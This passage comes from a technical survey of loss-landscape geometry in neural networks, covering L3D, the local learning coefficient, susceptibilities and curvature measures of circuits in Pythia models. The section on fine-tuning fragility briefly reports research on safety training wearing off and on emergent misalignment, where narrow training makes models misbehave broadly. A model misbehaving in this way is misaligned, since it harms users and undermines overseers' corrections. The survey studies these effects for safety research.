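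Ranking parts by Cᵢⱼ²λᵢμⱼ, which also accounts for their size, would avoid the reversal in this example. The objection doesn't affect the measured drop in recitation, because that measurement describes what the edited model did. But which directions count as flat depends partly on how training happened to scale the weights. In the vision transformers, stronger weight decay typically sharpened the contrast between steep and flat directions. That could be an effect of scaling, or the networks may have learned different things.

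### Keeping the examples separate

Averaging hides which examples make a direction steep. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduced local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), which keeps this information by using a separate gradient for each example. L3D looks for directions in parameter space, called subnetworks, such that each example's gradient can be rebuilt from just a few of them. In the table of 1,000 texts, rebuilding the gradient for text A would require the shared direction and the one for reciting A, but not the one for reciting B.

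For each example, L3D compares the network's output with its output on another example chosen at random, and calculates a gradient that shows how changing each weight would affect the difference between the two outputs. One learned map converts this gradient into an amount for each subnetwork. The method keeps the largest amounts, usually the top 10% across a batch of examples, and a second map rebuilds the gradient from them. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt gradients. The subnetworks have low rank. Unlike the parts in parameter decomposition, they don't have to add up to the network's weights.

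Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four toy networks. In the network that stores five features in a plane, L3D found one subnetwork per feature, with directions almost parallel to the original ones. The error in the rebuilt gradients was 19%, which the researchers attribute to interference when several features are active. In a larger network that outputs mixtures of ten inputs, the error was 6.4%, and the subnetworks gave estimates of the mixing coefficients with an R² of 0.92. A third network had 30 inputs that were active in groups of five, and L3D recovered all six groups.

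The hardest toy network used four hidden layers to square each of its five inputs. L3D again found one subnetwork per input, but with an error of 32%. Part of this error probably came from the settings, since keeping 10% of five subnetworks averages only half a subnetwork per example. When Chrisman and colleagues moved the weights along one subnetwork, the matching output changed a lot and the others changed little, even for fairly large moves.

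On real models, the evidence for L3D comes mostly from inspecting examples. Chrisman and colleagues split one attention block of TinyStories-8M, a small language model trained on children's stories, into 100 subnetworks. One mattered most after the words "Once upon", and another after "Thank", where the next word is usually "you". Most of the subnetworks seemed interpretable, but the error was 40%. In one block of an image classifier, the error was 23%, but 40% of the subnetworks were never used and many of the rest were harder to interpret. They did not test whether moving the weights along these subnetworks had the expected effects. Like APD, L3D relies on gradients, so it could miss mechanisms whose effects appear only when the weights change by larger amounts.

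### Why fine-tuning is easily undone

Fine-tuning a model on narrow data often produces changes that disappear when training continues on other text. This is a concern for safety training, which may wear off in the same way. In 2026, *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* measured how this happens in Pythia-70M. After fine-tuning the model, the researchers trained it on pretraining data again and split each step's effect on the fine-tuning loss into two terms:

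change in loss ≈ g · Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

Here Δ is the step in parameter space, and g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The first term is positive when the new training directly conflicts with the fine-tuning. The second depends on curvature and can raise the loss even without a conflict. If g is zero and the step has length 0.1, a curvature of 2 raises the loss by 0.01, but a curvature of 200 raises it by 1.

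The curvature term became more important as the share of fine-tuning data in the original mix of fine-tuning and pretraining data increased. The curvature along the steps that undid the fine-tuning also rose steadily with that share. This helps explain why mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning makes the result last longer. It also fits the table of 1,000 texts, in which a direction that looks flat on average can be very steep on narrow data. Pythia-70M is tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect could be quite different in large models.

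The same reasoning applies to abilities that a model loses during fine-tuning. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) approximate the rise in the pretraining loss from the squared distance the weights move and the curvature in that direction. They therefore change pretraining so that the model ends up in a flatter region. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path of training towards weights that matter for safety, even if the first step barely changes them.

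*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes an explanation other than curvature, arguing that models tend to return along a persistent direction set early in training. A change can also be easy to produce without following a flat direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) looked for a flat direction behind emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow examples of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. It found none, and the weight directions involved had about seven times the total curvature of comparable random ones.

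## How many directions in parameter space does the data fix?

We can count the directions that the data fix by counting those in which the Hessian shows positive curvature. This works if the loss rises quadratically in every direction that the data fix. But the loss near a trained network's weights can also rise like a fourth power, or stay flat along two lines that cross. In both cases the Hessian shows zero curvature, as it would if the loss were completely flat. Singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, handles these cases by measuring volume instead of curvature.

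Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information is positive in every direction. Otherwise the model is singular. Neural networks are singular because of their symmetries, and many classical results in statistics don't apply to them.

### Volume near a minimum

Let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Watanabe showed that, as ε shrinks towards zero,

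V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

where c is a constant. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply this law to a small region around one set of trained weights. They call λ the local learning coefficient (LLC) and m the local multiplicity. When m is 1 the logarithm disappears, and a tolerance 100 times smaller gives a volume 100^λ times smaller. A low LLC means that many nearby weights stay almost equally good as the tolerance tightens.

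Four simple losses show how this works. Each depends on two weights, u and v, that range from −1 to 1, and each has a minimum at u = v = 0.

For the loss u² + v², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a circle of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ is 1.

For (u + v)², only the sum of the weights matters, as it does for the outgoing weights of two identical neurons. The good weights form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½.

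The loss u²v² arises, up to a constant, when the network f(x) = uvx should always output zero. It is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the good weights lie close to the two axes. Their area is

4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

which gives λ = ½ and, because of the logarithm, m = 2.

For u⁴, with v unused, the good weights satisfy |u| ≤ ε^¼, so λ is ¼.

| Loss | Share of the square within 0.01 | Share within 0.0001 | λ | m |
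|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 1 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 9.8% | 1.0% | ½ | 1 |
| u²v² | 33% | 5.6% | ½ | 2 |
| u⁴ | 32% | 10% | ¼ | 1 |

At the minimum u = v = 0, the Hessian has two positive eigenvalues for u² + v² and one for (u + v)². Halving each count gives the correct λ. For u²v² and u⁴, every second derivative is zero there, so the count is zero even though the data do constrain the parameters.

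When a loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, their contributions to the LLC add up. A square contributes ½ and a fourth power ¼, so u² + v⁴ + w⁴ has an LLC of 1. The LLC is half the number of fixed directions only if a fourth power counts as half a direction. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) shows that one can detect these higher powers by tracking the Fisher information along a path to the minimum. For u⁴, the curvature at distance t from the minimum is 12t², so it falls to a quarter each time the distance halves, while for u² it stays constant.

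The LLC does not depend on how steep a fixed direction is. The losses u² + v² and 100u² + v² both have an LLC of 1. In the earlier two-weight network, rescaling the weights changes the trace of the Hessian but leaves the LLC at ½. When m is 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so the LLC, λ, is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights to the tighter tolerance.

### Why more data favours more complex solutions

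Bayesian learning doesn't select one set of weights. It gives every set a probability, which after n examples is proportional to

φ(w) e^(−nL(w))

where φ is the probability before any data and L is the average loss on the examples. Adding this up over a region of parameter space gives the region's share of the probability, up to a common factor. The region's free energy F is minus the logarithm of that sum, so lower free energy means more probability.

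The LLC enters through the volume. Each increase of 1/n in the loss divides e^(−nL) by e, so only weights within a few multiples of 1/n of the region's minimum contribute much. The sum is then roughly e^(−nL) times V(1/n), with L now the loss at the minimum. When m is 1, that volume is proportional to n^(−λ), which gives

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Watanabe's full formula also subtracts (m − 1) log log n and has a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

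The first term favours accurate solutions and the second favours simple ones, but the first grows much faster with n. Suppose a simple solution has an LLC of 10, an accurate one has an LLC of 50, and the simple one's loss is higher by 0.01. The penalty is then 0.01n for the simple solution's extra loss and 40 log n for the accurate solution's extra complexity.

| Examples | Penalty for higher loss | Penalty for higher LLC | Preferred solution |
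|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 368 | Simple |
| 42,600 | 426 | 426 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 461 | Accurate |

The switch is sudden because probability depends exponentially on free energy. With 1,000 fewer examples than at the crossing point, the simple solution is more than 8,000 times as probable as the accurate one, and with 1,000 more the odds are reversed. Researchers call such a switch a phase transition. The terms left out of this calculation can move the crossing point. For example, a constant difference of 9 in the free energies would shift it by about 1,000 examples.

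The LLC also affects predictions on new data. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the expected error of Bayesian prediction is about λ/n. If two solutions fit equally well, Bayesian learning therefore favours the one with the lower LLC, which should also generalise better.

### Estimating the LLC

No one can measure these volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues measure how much the loss rises, on average, at randomly chosen weights near the trained ones. Their method has four steps.

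1. Start from the trained weights w* and give nearby weights w a probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²). The first term favours low loss, and the second keeps the samples near w*. They set β to 1/log n.
2. Draw samples by a noisy version of gradient descent. At each step, calculate the gradient on a small batch of examples, move the weights downhill, pull them slightly back towards w*, and add random noise.
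3. Average the loss over the samples.
4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply the difference by nβ.

The estimate is therefore

λ̂ = nβ (average sampled loss − loss at w*)

If we ignore the pull towards w*, the samples for the loss u² have an average loss of 1/(2nβ), so the formula gives ½. For u⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), so the formula gives ¼. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.001 in the loss gives an LLC of about 72.

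Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices with no nonlinear function between them. Mathematicians have worked out the exact coefficients for these networks, and the estimates matched them closely for networks of up to 100 million parameters. No one knows the true value for ResNet18, an image classifier, so Lau and colleagues compared only networks trained in similar ways. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all gave lower estimates and better accuracy on new images.

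The estimates depend on the sampler's settings. If the steps are too small, the samples don't spread out enough, and if the gradient term is too large, the estimate can diverge. If the pull towards w* is too weak, the samples can move to a better solution. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that even the definition requires choosing how large a region to examine.

A test on polynomials shows what an estimate at a finite scale can miss. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 to 500 points. Lakkapragada expected an LLC of half the degree, but the estimates were lower, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval. Two polynomials that agree on an interval must have the same coefficients, so the paper's suggestion that different polynomials can agree there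 can't explain the result. Two other explanations are more likely. Five hundred points can't fix more than 500 coefficients, and on inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, x⁵⁰ is less than 10⁻¹⁵. Changing the coefficient of x⁵⁰ therefore has almost no effect on the loss, and the sampler moves freely along a direction that the data technically fixes. Such an estimate differs from the exact LLC but may be more useful for some purposes.

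### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a language model with two attention layers and about three million parameters. They divided training into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

| Training steps | Main change |
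|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model predicts from the current token alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form |
| After 17,000 | None found |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text, the head helps the model predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". It relies on the heads from the third stage, which record what came before each token.

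Other training runs had similar stages, so the boundaries probably aren't accidents of one run. The boundaries match internal changes less closely. The heads that later became induction heads started to connect with earlier heads during the second stage, and attention to previous tokens kept rising through the fourth. Hoogland and colleagues also knew about induction heads from earlier work, so they knew what to measure. In an unfamiliar model, the LLC curve might show that something had changed without showing what.

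They also studied a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned to make the best prediction possible without the examples, and then learned to use them. The LLC fell in two later stages, while many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that these zeroed weights made the output insensitive to many other weights, which would explain part of the fall. For this model, common summaries of the Hessian did not show the clear stage boundaries that the LLC did.

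Falling LLCs don't fit the usual account of phase transitions, in which a model's complexity rises as its loss falls. The language model's LLC also fell, during its third stage. A lower LLC at the same loss reduces the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues write that these stages have no full theoretical explanation.

### Sudden generalisation

The modular addition network fitted its training pairs long before it could answer new ones, a delay called grokking. If a memorised solution and a general one both have almost no training loss, the free energy favours the one with the lower LLC. This suggests that the LLC should fall when a network starts to generalise.

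Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, tested this on networks that add modulo 53 and use squares instead of ReLUs. Over 100 runs, the average LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new pairs increased. They estimated the LLC from the training pairs alone, so it gave information about generalisation that training accuracy, already near 100%, did not. The trace of the Hessian followed a similar course until the networks had generalised, but then began to rise while the LLC continued to fall and then levelled off.

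Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLCs of memorising and general solutions, but these don't establish which is lower, so the evidence that the LLC falls during grokking comes from the measurements. For addition modulo p with K hidden neurons, the formula for the general solution is ½K(3p − 1), and the upper limit for the memorising solution is ½pK. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the general solution's value is 80,896 and the memorising solution's limit is 27,136. These aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula holds the first layer's weights fixed and leaves out any directions they would add. The general solution's value is also lower if the network has fewer distinct useful neurons, but here it falls below 27,136 only if about two thirds of the neurons contribute nothing new.

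Predicting when a network will generalise is harder. Lakkapragada proposed, by analogy with chemical reactions, that the time a transition takes depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained to add modulo 53, 168 generalised. Their timing followed the expected trend, but the change in free energy explained little of the variation between runs. In small networks that store features in superposition, the trend went the opposite way, but a different rule for detecting transitions reversed it. The speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, which the free energies of the two states alone don't determine.

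### A check on larger models

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated LLCs for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. No one knows the true LLCs of models like these, so they compared their estimates with how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a fixed amount.

Information theory gives a reason to expect a connection. One way to send a dataset is to describe a model and then use it to encode the data. A solution that occupies a large volume of parameter space needs less precise weights, so its description can be shorter. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, for n examples, a suitable code produces a message about λ log n longer than encoding the data with the true distribution would.

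In the experiments, models with higher estimated LLCs were generally harder to compress. The clearest results came from quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer distinct values. Over much of training, the estimated LLC had a linear relationship with the number of bits needed. This is good evidence that the estimates reflect a real property of large models, but weaker evidence that they equal the theoretical coefficients. Rounding and sampling both disturb all the weights at once and measure the rise in loss, so comparing them would not reveal a fault that affects both in the same way.

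### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems concern a probability distribution over all possible weights as the number of examples grows, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows one path through parameter space. In the 2024 AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, who helped develop the LLC, said that applying the Bayesian account of phase transitions to this kind of training is "not a theoretically justified step".

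Gradient descent and Bayesian learning may be connected. Gradient descent on small batches is noisy, and Cullen and colleagues cite work showing that this noise can make it behave approximately like sampling from a Bayesian distribution. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) compares the two processes in tiny networks. In every transition observed under gradient descent, the loss fell and the LLC rose, as in the free-energy example. Calculated free energies suggested that several of these transitions also happen in Bayesian learning as the amount of data grows.

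Murfet's main reason for optimism is the deep linear network, which learns a linear map in stages. It first finds a good approximation of rank one, then of rank two, and so on, and the estimated LLC jumps as each stage begins. In the simplest case, with two layers and suitable starting weights, the strength a of each singular direction follows the equation

rate of change of a = (2/τ) a(s − a)

where s is the direction's final strength and τ is a constant. When a is small, it grows at a rate proportional to s, so the network learns strong directions first.

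Bayesian learning includes strong directions first, as gradient descent does, but for a different reason. Leaving out a direction of strength s adds ½s² to the loss, so little data is needed to justify including a strong one. Gradient descent follows this order even if the dataset never changes, because strong directions grow faster. This shared order shows that the two processes can pass through similar solutions, but not that a preference for low free energy drives gradient descent.

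Other differences are harder to reconcile. In grokking, the network changes while the number of examples stays fixed, so n, which grows in the theorems, can't represent training time. Gradient descent also depends on the starting weights and may never reach the solution with the lowest free energy. During a plateau, the network may be near a saddle point, where the loss can still fall in some directions. Levine points out that the volume law breaks down there, because many nearby weights have a lower loss and their volume doesn't shrink to zero. Lau's method still produces a number at such a point, but what quantity it should estimate is an open problem.

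Shirodkar's results about how curvature changes along a training path apply only to algorithms that treat equivalent weights in equivalent ways, so they don't cover Adam, a popular algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, see SLT and theories that analyse training directly as different sets of tools for the same goal, and expect researchers on each side to learn from the other.

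For now, changes in the LLC during training are more trustworthy than its exact value or predictions of what training will do next. Murfet also trusts changes in the estimates more than their absolute values.

### What a single coefficient leaves out

Two networks can have the same LLC but differ in what they have learned. The modular addition network used five of 56 possible frequencies. Suppose we build a second network by giving each number the weights that the first network used for its double, modulo 113. Doubling preserves addition, so the new network is just as accurate, but each frequency has changed (14, for example, has become 28). Its weights are a rearrangement of the old ones, so its LLC over all pairs of numbers is identical. We therefore can't identify a network's frequencies from its LLC, which measures only how tightly the data constrain the weights.

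A low LLC doesn't guarantee a desirable solution either. Levine notes that SLT doesn't determine whether the favoured solution does what its designers intended or relies on a shortcut that works only on the training distribution. It's also unclear whether people can always understand the simplest solution. Levine poses a version of this question as an open problem for networks that do modular addition with squares. He asks whether, among all perfect solutions in a region that contains a Fourier solution, those with the lowest LLC must have neurons that each use a single frequency, and suggests starting with addition modulo 5 and nine hidden neurons.

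Large models add a further difficulty because they learn many things at once. Murfet gives the example of a model that develops one structure while steadily memorising the names of US presidents. A coefficient for the whole network combines these changes, so a sharp transition in one part may not show up in the total.

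## Can loss geometry show which part of a network does what?

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduced refined local learning coefficients to study the parts of a network separately. These are computed by varying only some of the weights or by measuring the loss on only one kind of data.

### One attention head at a time

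An attention head's refined coefficient has the same definition as the LLC, except that only the head's weights vary and all the others keep their trained values. The loss can be the average over the training data or over a narrower dataset, such as computer code. Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient with the standard LLC sampler, restricted to the head's weights.

Refined coefficients don't add up to the coefficient of the whole network. For example, the loss (u + v)² has an LLC of ½, but u and v each have a refined coefficient of ½.

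Wang and colleagues studied the small two-layer transformer in which Hoogland and colleagues had found stages of training. They estimated a coefficient for each of its 16 heads throughout training, then grouped the heads by how their coefficients changed. The groups matched the types of head they had identified separately from attention patterns and ablations: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, and "multigram" heads, which help predict common token sequences, some with gaps. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients tended to memorise more of these sequences, while heads with lower coefficients followed simple rules such as matching brackets.

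The coefficients therefore sorted the heads correctly, but the names of the groups came from other methods. Wang and colleagues write that they needed the coefficients' curves over the whole of training, not just their final values, to group the heads confidently.

The two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient than the other on code, which suggested that it specialised in patterns common in code. Ablation supported this, since the predictions that worsened most without that head involved more punctuation and special characters than those that worsened most without the other.

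Wang and colleagues also measured the coefficients on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple sequences. Partway through training, the coefficients of some first-layer heads fell on this text, suggesting that the heads were shifting from simple sequences to another role. Further interventions indicated that these heads had begun to pass information to heads in the second layer, including one that closes nested brackets. In both cases, the researchers used the coefficients to decide which heads to investigate, then used interventions to find out what those heads did.

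### How a head responds to a change in the data

A susceptibility measures how much a part of the network would respond to a slight change in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, replace a small share h of the training data with data of another kind, such as legal text. Let φ be any quantity that depends on the weights, and let ⟨φ⟩ be its average over weights sampled near the trained ones. The susceptibility is

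χ = (1/nβ) × (rate of change of ⟨φ⟩ with h, at h = 0) = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

where L is the loss on the original data, L′ is the loss on the new data, and nβ is the same factor as in the LLC estimator. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The second expression makes the method practical, because it requires samples only for the original data. Adding new data makes a weight setting less probable if it does badly on that data, and the covariance gives the resulting shift in the average of φ.

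To study one head, Baker and colleagues let φ be the rise in the overall loss when only that head's weights change. The "new data" can be a single token y in a context x, which gives

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where ℓ is the loss on that token. Suppose the sampler tries four settings of a head's weights:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in overall loss | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |
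| Change in loss on token A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.025 |
| Change in loss on token B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.0125 |
| Change in loss on token C | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.025 |

Disturbing the head worsens the prediction of token A more than that of the average token, so the head probably helps to predict A. Baker and colleagues call this expression. Disturbing the head makes token C more likely, so the head probably lowers C's probability, which they call suppression. Tokens B and C both have positive susceptibilities, even though the head has no effect on B, because the formula compares each token with the average. A positive susceptibility alone is therefore weak evidence of suppression.

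### Finding a known circuit

Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the same small transformer, using 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text. They put the results in a table with a row for each token and a column for each head, then used principal component analysis to look for the main patterns of variation.

The first pattern was almost the same for every head and accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It mainly separated the ends of words from spaces and the starts of words. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from all the others. The same separation appeared in all four training runs.

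Baker and colleagues didn't give the method information about which heads belonged to the circuit, so this is good evidence that the responses reflect what heads do. It is weaker evidence that the method could reveal an unknown circuit, because someone who didn't know about induction heads might have overlooked a pattern that explained so little of the variance. A third pattern corresponded less clearly to the bracket-matching heads.

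The susceptibilities of individual tokens correlated very little with the change in loss when a head was ablated. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. It also means that a token's susceptibility doesn't predict how removing the head will affect the loss on that token. Baker and colleagues name the sampler as their main limitation, because the effect of its settings on the results "remains poorly understood".

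### Clusters of tokens

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They took 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 kinds of text. For each token, they calculated a list of susceptibilities, one per attention head. After removing the variation that all heads shared, they linked each token to those with the most similar lists. They then found 510 groups of tokens with many links inside the group and few to tokens outside it.

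The clusters depend on how a token is used as well as which token it is. Asterisks used for multiplication fall in different clusters from those used for italics, and the opening bracket in f(x) is separate from the one in a list labelled (a), (b), (c). Conversely, "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject.

Gordon and colleagues had a language model label each cluster, then reviewed the labels by hand. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members. They also compared the clusters with the features of sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M. Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched a feature, meaning that the feature was unusually active on that cluster's tokens but not on those of other clusters. They caution against reading too much into this match rate, partly because a token can activate several features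 but belongs to only one cluster.

For the third check, Gordon and colleagues recalculated the susceptibilities in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Tokens from the same Pythia-14M cluster still tended to be near one another, while random groups did not. But when they searched for new clusters in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. Possible reasons include less accurate sampling in larger parameter spaces and a wider range of responses that blurs the boundaries between clusters.

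### Do the clusters describe the model or its data?

Clusters that appear in models of different sizes could come mainly from the text that all the models learned from. Gordon and colleagues address this by writing the list of susceptibilities for a token y in context x as

χ(x, y) = Σ s_αβ(x, y) χ_αβ − constant

Each term of this sum stands for a pattern in the data. The number s_αβ depends only on the data and measures how much the pattern accounts for y following x. The vector χ_αβ measures how strongly each head responds to the pattern, so it also depends on the model.

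For example, a sentence may be followed by a new line or a capitalised word. One pattern in the data is the average of these two continuations, and another is the contrast between them. If the model has learned which contexts favour a new line, it will respond strongly to the contrast, and the two kinds of token can form separate clusters. If it hasn't, its response will be close to zero and the tokens will stay together, even though the contrast exists in the data.

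The clusters therefore describe the distinctions in the data that the model responds to. This account explains why clusters could form, but it doesn't prove that each one corresponds to a single pattern, because no one can calculate all the patterns in natural text. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) provides some evidence that the data alone don't produce the clusters. It maps the susceptibilities of the three-million-parameter transformer during training. According to Gordon and colleagues' summary, the responses to patterns such as induction start small and grow quickly as the model develops.

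The clusters are groups of tokens, not parts of the network. A cluster of closing quotation marks shows that the heads respond distinctively to those tokens, but it doesn't explain how any head predicts a closing quotation mark.

Using susceptibilities to change a model would test them more directly. *Patterning* (2026) reverses the calculation, starting from a desired change in the model's structure and looking for a change in the data that should produce it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies this to reducing biases in reward models, which score the answers of other models during training. If the measured responses were mostly noise, data chosen this way should not have the intended effects. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises a related concern. Susceptibilities are averages over sampled weights, so they don't show whether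 continuing training would produce the same response each time.

### Inputs that depend on the same weights

The loss kernel uses similar samples to compare inputs without dividing the network into components. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, define it for two inputs z and z′ as

K(z, z′) = Cov(ℓ(z), ℓ(z′))

where the covariance is over weights sampled near the trained ones. If changes that raise the loss on one input also tend to raise it on the other, the network probably relies on some of the same weights for both. If the network handled two tasks with entirely separate sets of weights, the covariance between their losses would be zero.

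Adam and colleagues tested this on a transformer trained to add and divide modulo 97. The covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, and the two kinds of problem formed separate clusters. This was a fairly easy test because each task had its own input tokens. The researchers also didn't know whether the network used separate mechanisms for the two tasks. In an image classifier, the kernel sorted pictures into groups resembling a standard hierarchy of categories, with animals apart from objects and dogs apart from birds. This structure was absent before training. The kernel can suggest that two inputs share a mechanism, but it doesn't show where in the network that mechanism is.

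### A circuit found without geometry

The small transformer gave encouraging results, but until recently no one had compared this kind of geometry with a known circuit in a large pretrained language model. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) made this comparison in Pythia-1B. Ji, Wang and Sun treated each of the model's 128 attention heads and 16 MLP layers as a component, 144 in total, and studied all 154 published training checkpoints.

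The task was to continue strings of nested brackets such as "( [ ] )". A program can solve it with a stack, a list that gains an entry when a bracket opens and loses its last entry when one closes. When the next token was a closing bracket, the final model's top prediction was correct 59.5% of the time. In most of its errors, it predicted an opening bracket, which was usually also legal. When only the four closing brackets were compared, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

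Ji and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 components by standard methods, including ablation, without using geometry. Early components encode the current bracket and update a representation of the stack. Later heads read off which type of bracket must close next, and the last MLP layers adjust the prediction. To test this, the researchers removed the 24 directions that represent the stack from the outputs of the components that write to it. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, but removing 24 random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

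### Four measures of a component's geometry

Ji and colleagues then changed the weights of one component at a time and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. They expressed each change relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix. For random changes of size r, the average divergence is approximately

Ar² + Br⁴

A is the paper's "Fisher trace", half the sum of the component's curvatures in all directions. It measures how sensitive the predictions are to random changes in the component's weights. B, the quartic coefficient, is positive when the divergence rises faster than it would from curvature alone and negative when it rises more slowly.

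The third measure is the gain Fisher, the curvature along a single direction, in which the component's whole output gets slightly stronger or weaker. The fourth counts steep directions. If the curvatures are μ₁, μ₂ and so on, the LLC estimator gives, for a purely quadratic loss,

½ Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ)

where τ plays the role of nβ. A direction contributes almost ½ if its curvature is well above 1/(τr²) and almost nothing if it is well below. Ji and colleagues call the result at large τ the large-temperature count, although τ is an inverse temperature. For a component with only three directions, the count and the Fisher trace can behave very differently:

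| | Curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01 | Curvatures 200, 1 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 50.5 | 100.5 |
| Count at τr² = 100 | 1.245 | 1.245 |

Doubling the largest curvature nearly doubles the trace, but the count stays the same because that direction already contributed its full ½.

In Pythia-1B, the curvatures showed no gap between steep and flat directions, so the count kept growing as τ increased. The number of directions that the data fix therefore depended on the cutoff the researchers chose. The quartic term made up only about 0.03% of the estimate at τr² = 10,000. As long as the weights stayed close enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate almost entirely measured ordinary curvature, and the higher powers that distinguish the LLC from a Hessian-based count contributed very little.

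### Does the geometry match the causal effects?

For the final model, Ji and colleagues ranked all 144 components by an LLC estimate and by the effect of ablating them. The rank correlation was 0.64 on the bracket strings. The LLC ranking was almost identical to the ranking by Fisher trace (a correlation of 0.997), so the agreement with ablation is evidence for curvature in general, not for anything specific to singular learning theory.

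The rank correlation between the LLC estimate and ablation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, and for attention heads alone it was −0.18. The natural text had only 177 positions to score, compared with 5,493 in the bracket strings, and the researchers hadn't identified the circuit there. The results also depended on how they measured distance in parameter space. Using the same absolute scale for every weight, instead of one relative to the weight's matrix, raised the correlations to 0.86 and 0.56. This also changed the overall size of the perturbations, but it shows that the objection about rescaling weights matters in practice here.

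A separate question is whether the geometry of a component changes at the same time as its causal role. Ji and colleagues compared changes from each checkpoint to the next, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. They adjusted the last two measures for the Fisher trace as well. The table gives the median correlation over all components:

| Measurement | With the component's own ablation effect | With the median ablation effect across the model |
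|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Large-temperature count | 0.40 | 0.13 |

A component's Fisher trace follows the typical trend across the model almost as well as it follows the component's own effect (second column), so the correlation of 0.51 is weaker evidence that geometry tracks function than it first appears. The trace does carry some component-specific information, since for 82% of components it correlated more strongly with the component's own effect than it typically did with another component's.

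One reason for the shared trend is that a component's Fisher trace depends on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models from pairs of checkpoints to find which weights caused the trace to change. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, earlier parts of the network for 35%, and later parts for 44%. A head's trace can therefore rise while its own weights stay the same.

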